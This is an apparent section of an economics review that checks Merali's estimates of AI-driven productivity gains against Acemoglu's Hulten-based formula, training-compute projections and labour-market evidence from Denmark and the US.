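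Merali plans a standing panel, ECONbench, in which consultants, data analysts, lawyers and financial analysts would do standardised tasks whenever a major model comes out. No results appear to be public yet. Repeating the same tasks would measure each model's usefulness directly, whatever mix of training, methods and run-time reasoning went into it. But tasks as short as those he has used so far would miss most of what agents can do.

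## From time saved on a task to national productivity

### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

Making translators 12% faster adds almost nothing to a country's output, because translation is a tiny part of the economy. To turn savings on tasks into a national figure, Merali used a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who based it on a theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978. According to Hulten's theorem, a small cost saving in one activity raises total productivity by that saving times the activity's share of the economy. Total productivity is output relative to all inputs, including machines and buildings as well as labour. If translation makes up 0.5% of an economy and its cost falls by 10%, the country can produce everything it did before with 0.05% fewer resources.

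Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, applied the theorem to every task that AI might help with. His estimate for ten years multiplies four numbers:

0.199 × 0.27 × 0.57 × 0.23 ≈ 0.007

The 19.9% is the share of tasks exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or speed them up. The 27% is the average saving in two early experiments, 14% for call-centre workers and 40% for professional writers. The 0.57 is labour's share of the cost of exposed tasks, included because the saving applies only to labour and not to other costs such as office space. The 23% is the share of exposed tasks that companies could profitably hand to AI within the decade. Multiplying the four numbers gives a productivity gain of 0.7% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year.

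Acemoglu suspects that even this is too high. The early experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with a clear measure of success. Many other tasks depend heavily on context and have no such measure, so he expects smaller savings there. He also warns that some new uses of AI, such as manipulating people online, could raise measured output while making people worse off.

Later experiments have the same bias toward easy tasks. *AI and jobs*, a literature review by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found that over 70% of experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Productivity gains were about 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments in real workplaces. They were generally lower still in natural experiments, where researchers study a change they did not arrange.

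### How 0.7% became 6.9%

Merali kept Acemoglu's figures for the exposed share and the labour share but changed the other two. The table shows the results of making his changes one at a time (own calculations).

| Assumption | Saving per task | Profitable share | National gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 27% | 23% | 0.7% |
| AI is profitable for every exposed task | 27% | 100% | 3.1% |
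| Workers use the largest model Merali tested | 40.2% | 100% | 4.6% |
| Workers use a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP | 61.2% | 100% | 6.9% |

The profitability assumption multiplies the estimate by 4.3, and the larger savings multiply it by 2.3. If Acemoglu's 23% were kept, the scaling results would raise his estimate only from 0.7% to 1.6%.

Merali has good reason to reject the 23% figure. That figure comes from research on computer vision, which can require cameras and other expensive equipment, whereas running the models for all the assisted translations in his experiment cost less than a dollar. Prices have also fallen quickly. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the price of a token (roughly a word fragment) from a model of a given ability falls by 97% a year, or by 94% after adjusting for longer responses.

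But the price of running a model is only part of what a company pays to use one. It also has to connect the model to its records, train its staff and decide who checks the output. The 23% was the only number in Acemoglu's formula that accounted for limited adoption. By setting it to 100%, Merali assumes that within ten years AI will be helping with every exposed task in the country.

To get from 27% to 61.2%, he estimated what the call-centre and writing experiments would have found with better models. He assumed that the gain from a small model, as a fraction of the gain from a large one, is the same for every task as it is for translation. The call-centre model was trained with around 10²³ FLOP. In translation, Merali calculates, a model of that size delivers 54.9% of the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model he tested. Call-centre workers using Claude would therefore gain

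14% / 0.549 = 25.5%

The writers used a model of around 10²⁴ FLOP, which delivers 72.8% of Claude's gain in translation, so scaling their 40% to Claude's level gives 54.9%. Merali then extends both figures to a model of 10³⁰ FLOP and gets 39.1% and 84.4%. He gives their average as 61.2%. The correct average is 61.75%, but the difference barely affects the result.

This last step extrapolates to 10,000 times the largest training compute on his charts, and he does not show how he did it. His figures imply that the 10³⁰ FLOP model saves about 1.5 times as much time as Claude. The straight line he fitted to translation times gives a ratio of 2.0, but the writers would then save 110% of their time, which is impossible. The constant-percentage curve gives a ratio of 1.6 and a national gain of 7.3% (own calculations).

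Merali argues that assuming other tasks follow the same pattern as translation probably understates their gains, because translators are among the workers most exposed to AI. This would be true if small models already gave translators most of the help AI can offer, so that other workers had more to gain from large models. But Merali also writes that translators should gain disproportionately from the move to larger models, which would mean the assumption overstates the gains in other tasks. Exposure is a poor guide in either case, because it measures how much of a job AI can help with, not how quickly that help improves.

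### The 10³⁰ FLOP model

Merali attributes the 10³⁰ FLOP figure to Epoch AI and calls it conservative. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, gives a figure one-fifth as large, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch judged that this amount of training compute would be feasible, but noted that developers would have to be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

The largest known training run is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Newer models may have used more, but their developers have mostly not disclosed the figures. Training a model with 10³⁰ FLOP would take 2,000 times as much compute as Grok 4. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a 2,000-fold increase takes 4.7 years, until spring 2030 (own calculation). Merali's date is therefore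 possible, but only if growth does not slow.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that growth will probably continue until 2030, and lists nervous investors, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not. Data movement is also an obstacle, because a training run that uses more chips has to move more data between and within them. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with existing technology, a three-month run cannot efficiently exceed 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

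The national estimate is not very sensitive to the training compute of the largest model in 2030. On the constant-percentage curve, replacing 10³⁰ FLOP with 2 × 10²⁹ lowers the gain from 7.3% to 7.0%, and replacing it with 2 × 10²⁸ lowers the gain to 6.4% (own calculations). Uncertainty about adoption affects the estimate far more.

### How 6.9% became 20%

In the 2025 study, Merali replaced the 27% with his own results for office workers. He started from the 81.3% rise in earnings per minute with any AI and assumed that task times would keep falling by 8% a year. After five years, output per hour relative to a worker without AI would be

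1.813 / 0.92⁵ ≈ 2.751

This is a rise of 175.1%, which he used as the average for the decade. The national gain is then

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199

or about 20%.

However, a 175% rise in output per hour is a cost saving of 64%, because a worker who produces 2.751 times as much per hour needs only 36% of the original time for each task. With 64% in the formula instead of 175%, the national gain is 7.2%, close to the 6.9% from the translation study. Almost all of the apparent increase from 7% to 20% therefore comes from measuring the gain differently, not from the new experiment.

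Economists often use a third measure, the change in the natural logarithm, which gives 11.5%. The choice makes almost no difference for small changes. If output per hour rises by 2%, the logarithmic change is 1.98% and the cost saving is 1.96%. Hulten's theorem is exact only for changes so small that the three measures coincide, so it doesn't determine which measure to use for a large change.

The answer depends on how much more of the work people buy when it gets cheaper. A large improvement is a series of small ones, and each raises national productivity in proportion to the activity's share of the economy at that point. The labour cost of exposed tasks starts at 11.3% of the economy (0.199 × 0.57). The table shows what has to happen to that share for each measure to be right (own calculations).

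| Measure of the gain | Size | National gain | Response of buyers | Final share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost saving | 64% | 7.2% | They buy the same quantities | 4% |
| Change in logarithm | 101% | 11.5% | They spend the same share of their money | 11% |
| Rise in output per hour | 175% | 19.9% | They buy much more of the cheaper work | 26% |

The 19.9% figure requires an elasticity of substitution of two, which means that when exposed work becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, buyers increase their relative use of it by about 2%. Merali gives no evidence that buyers respond that strongly.

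Two of his other choices affect the result. He used the gain at year five, but growth over a full decade depends on the level reached at year ten. With the year-ten level, his formula gives 36%, or 8.6% with cost savings. He also started from a gain of 81.3%, but total base pay divided by total time rose by only about 7% with AI. Starting from 7% and using cost savings at year five lowers the national gain to about 4% (own calculations).

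### Bottlenecks and adoption

On these estimates, most work is not exposed to AI, which limits the gains from doing exposed tasks faster. If AI reduced the labour cost of every exposed task to zero and people bought the same quantities as before, costs across the economy would fall by 11.3%. A 20% gain therefore requires people to buy much more of what AI makes cheaper. They might, since a company that now translates only its contracts could start translating its internal documents too. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for skills AI can replace, such as writing and translation, has fallen by 20–50% on online freelancing platforms. But this is demand for human freelancers, so the total amount of translation could still have grown.

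The exposed share could also change. Acemoglu's 19.9% rests on a 2023 assessment of what language models could do, and Merali used it unchanged for models of 2030 and beyond. If AI came to help with twice as many tasks, each of Merali's estimates would double.

Workplaces may be slow to benefit from AI even where it can help. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven highly exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the tools arrived. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, users' pay and hours had changed no differently from non-users', and the confidence intervals rule out average effects above 2%.

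*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), the paper's earlier version, reports that users saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours. Experiments in the same occupations often found gains above 15%. For comparison, saving 61.2% of the time spent on 19.9% of tasks would save about 12% of working time across the whole economy, including jobs that AI hardly affects (own calculation).

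Productivity could have risen even though pay stayed flat. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated in 2025 that only 3–7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. Recorded hours are also a weak test, because 85% of users in the later version spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. Some of those tasks, such as checking AI output, exist only because of AI.

The Danish results may also reflect an early stage of adoption. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which companies first spend time and money on training and reorganization and see the benefits later. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 7% of workers used them daily. Where employers encouraged their use and provided both chatbots and training, 28% did, and 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. These differences suggest that average savings could grow as more employers do the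 same, though they do not come from a randomized trial. The workers were also using 2024 chatbots, so the results are better evidence of how quickly gains arrive than of how large they will eventually be.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that US employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among early-career workers in Denmark, but companies that had adopted chatbots were not driving it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes the evidence on current effects as inconclusive. A fall in employment also does not show how much more the remaining workers produce.

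### Is the estimate a lower bound?

Merali suggests that his figures may be too low because the calculation assumes that AI does not speed up research or change which tasks people do. A one-off saving raises the level of output, but faster research could make output grow faster every year. Leaving out research could therefore matter more than everything the formula includes.

In the translation study, Merali supported this argument with two examples, AI's prediction of protein structures and a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on the discovery of new materials. The materials paper is no longer usable evidence, because in May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Toner-Rodgers had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Merali's 2025 study makes the same argument but cites only the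 protein work.

The protein work shows that AI can speed up part of scientific research, but not how much faster the whole economy would grow, because laboratories still have to test discoveries and companies have to turn them into products. Leaving out one large benefit does not make the estimate a lower bound, because other assumptions are generous. The estimate assumes full adoption within ten years, and the 20% figure also assumes a very strong response from buyers.

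### Official productivity figures

If spread evenly over ten years, Merali's 6.9% would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth and his 20% would add about 1.8 points, compared with 0.07 points for Acemoglu's estimate (own calculations).

Economists cannot yet tell from official growth rates which forecast is closest, because nobody can observe how fast productivity would have grown without AI. If output per hour grew by 2% in a year, AI might have contributed about 0.1 percentage points, as Acemoglu forecasts, or about 1.8, as in the larger of Merali's forecasts. Output per hour is also a slightly different measure from the one in the forecasts. It rises when companies give workers more equipment, whereas the forecasts concern output relative to all inputs. Finally, the gains may arrive unevenly, so a slow start would not refute a forecast for the whole decade.

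Korinek and McKelvey add that AI is hard to see in national accounts. Spending on it is scattered across dozens of industry categories, and most of what AI produces is an input to other goods, which statisticians don't count separately in GDP. They estimate that spending on AI computation in the United States rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025, and that AI output adjusted for quality grew more than twentyfold a year. Yet when they wrote in May 2026, productivity statistics had "barely ticked up". Part of the explanation may be that their quality adjustment relies on benchmark scores, and they acknowledge that better scores may not bring a matching increase in economic value.

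### Who has used the work

Merali appears to have made the most substantial use of the translation study so far, in the 2025 study. *Claims about AI productivity improvements*, a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the 2025 study's abstract without comment.

CLEAR Global, a nonprofit that works on access to information in different languages, used the translation study to argue for more investment in data for languages that AI handles badly. It also doubts that translators will earn more, because clients often pay much less for correcting a machine's translation than for a full one. Merali's experiment could not test this because he fixed the pay per text. Who gains makes little difference to national productivity, because under Hulten's theorem, a saving counts whether the translator or the client keeps it.

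Merali's regressions show that Arabic translations took about a minute longer than Spanish ones. They do not show that Arabic translators were slower with AI than without it, so they do not support the article's further suggestion that language models may slow down translation into Arabic.
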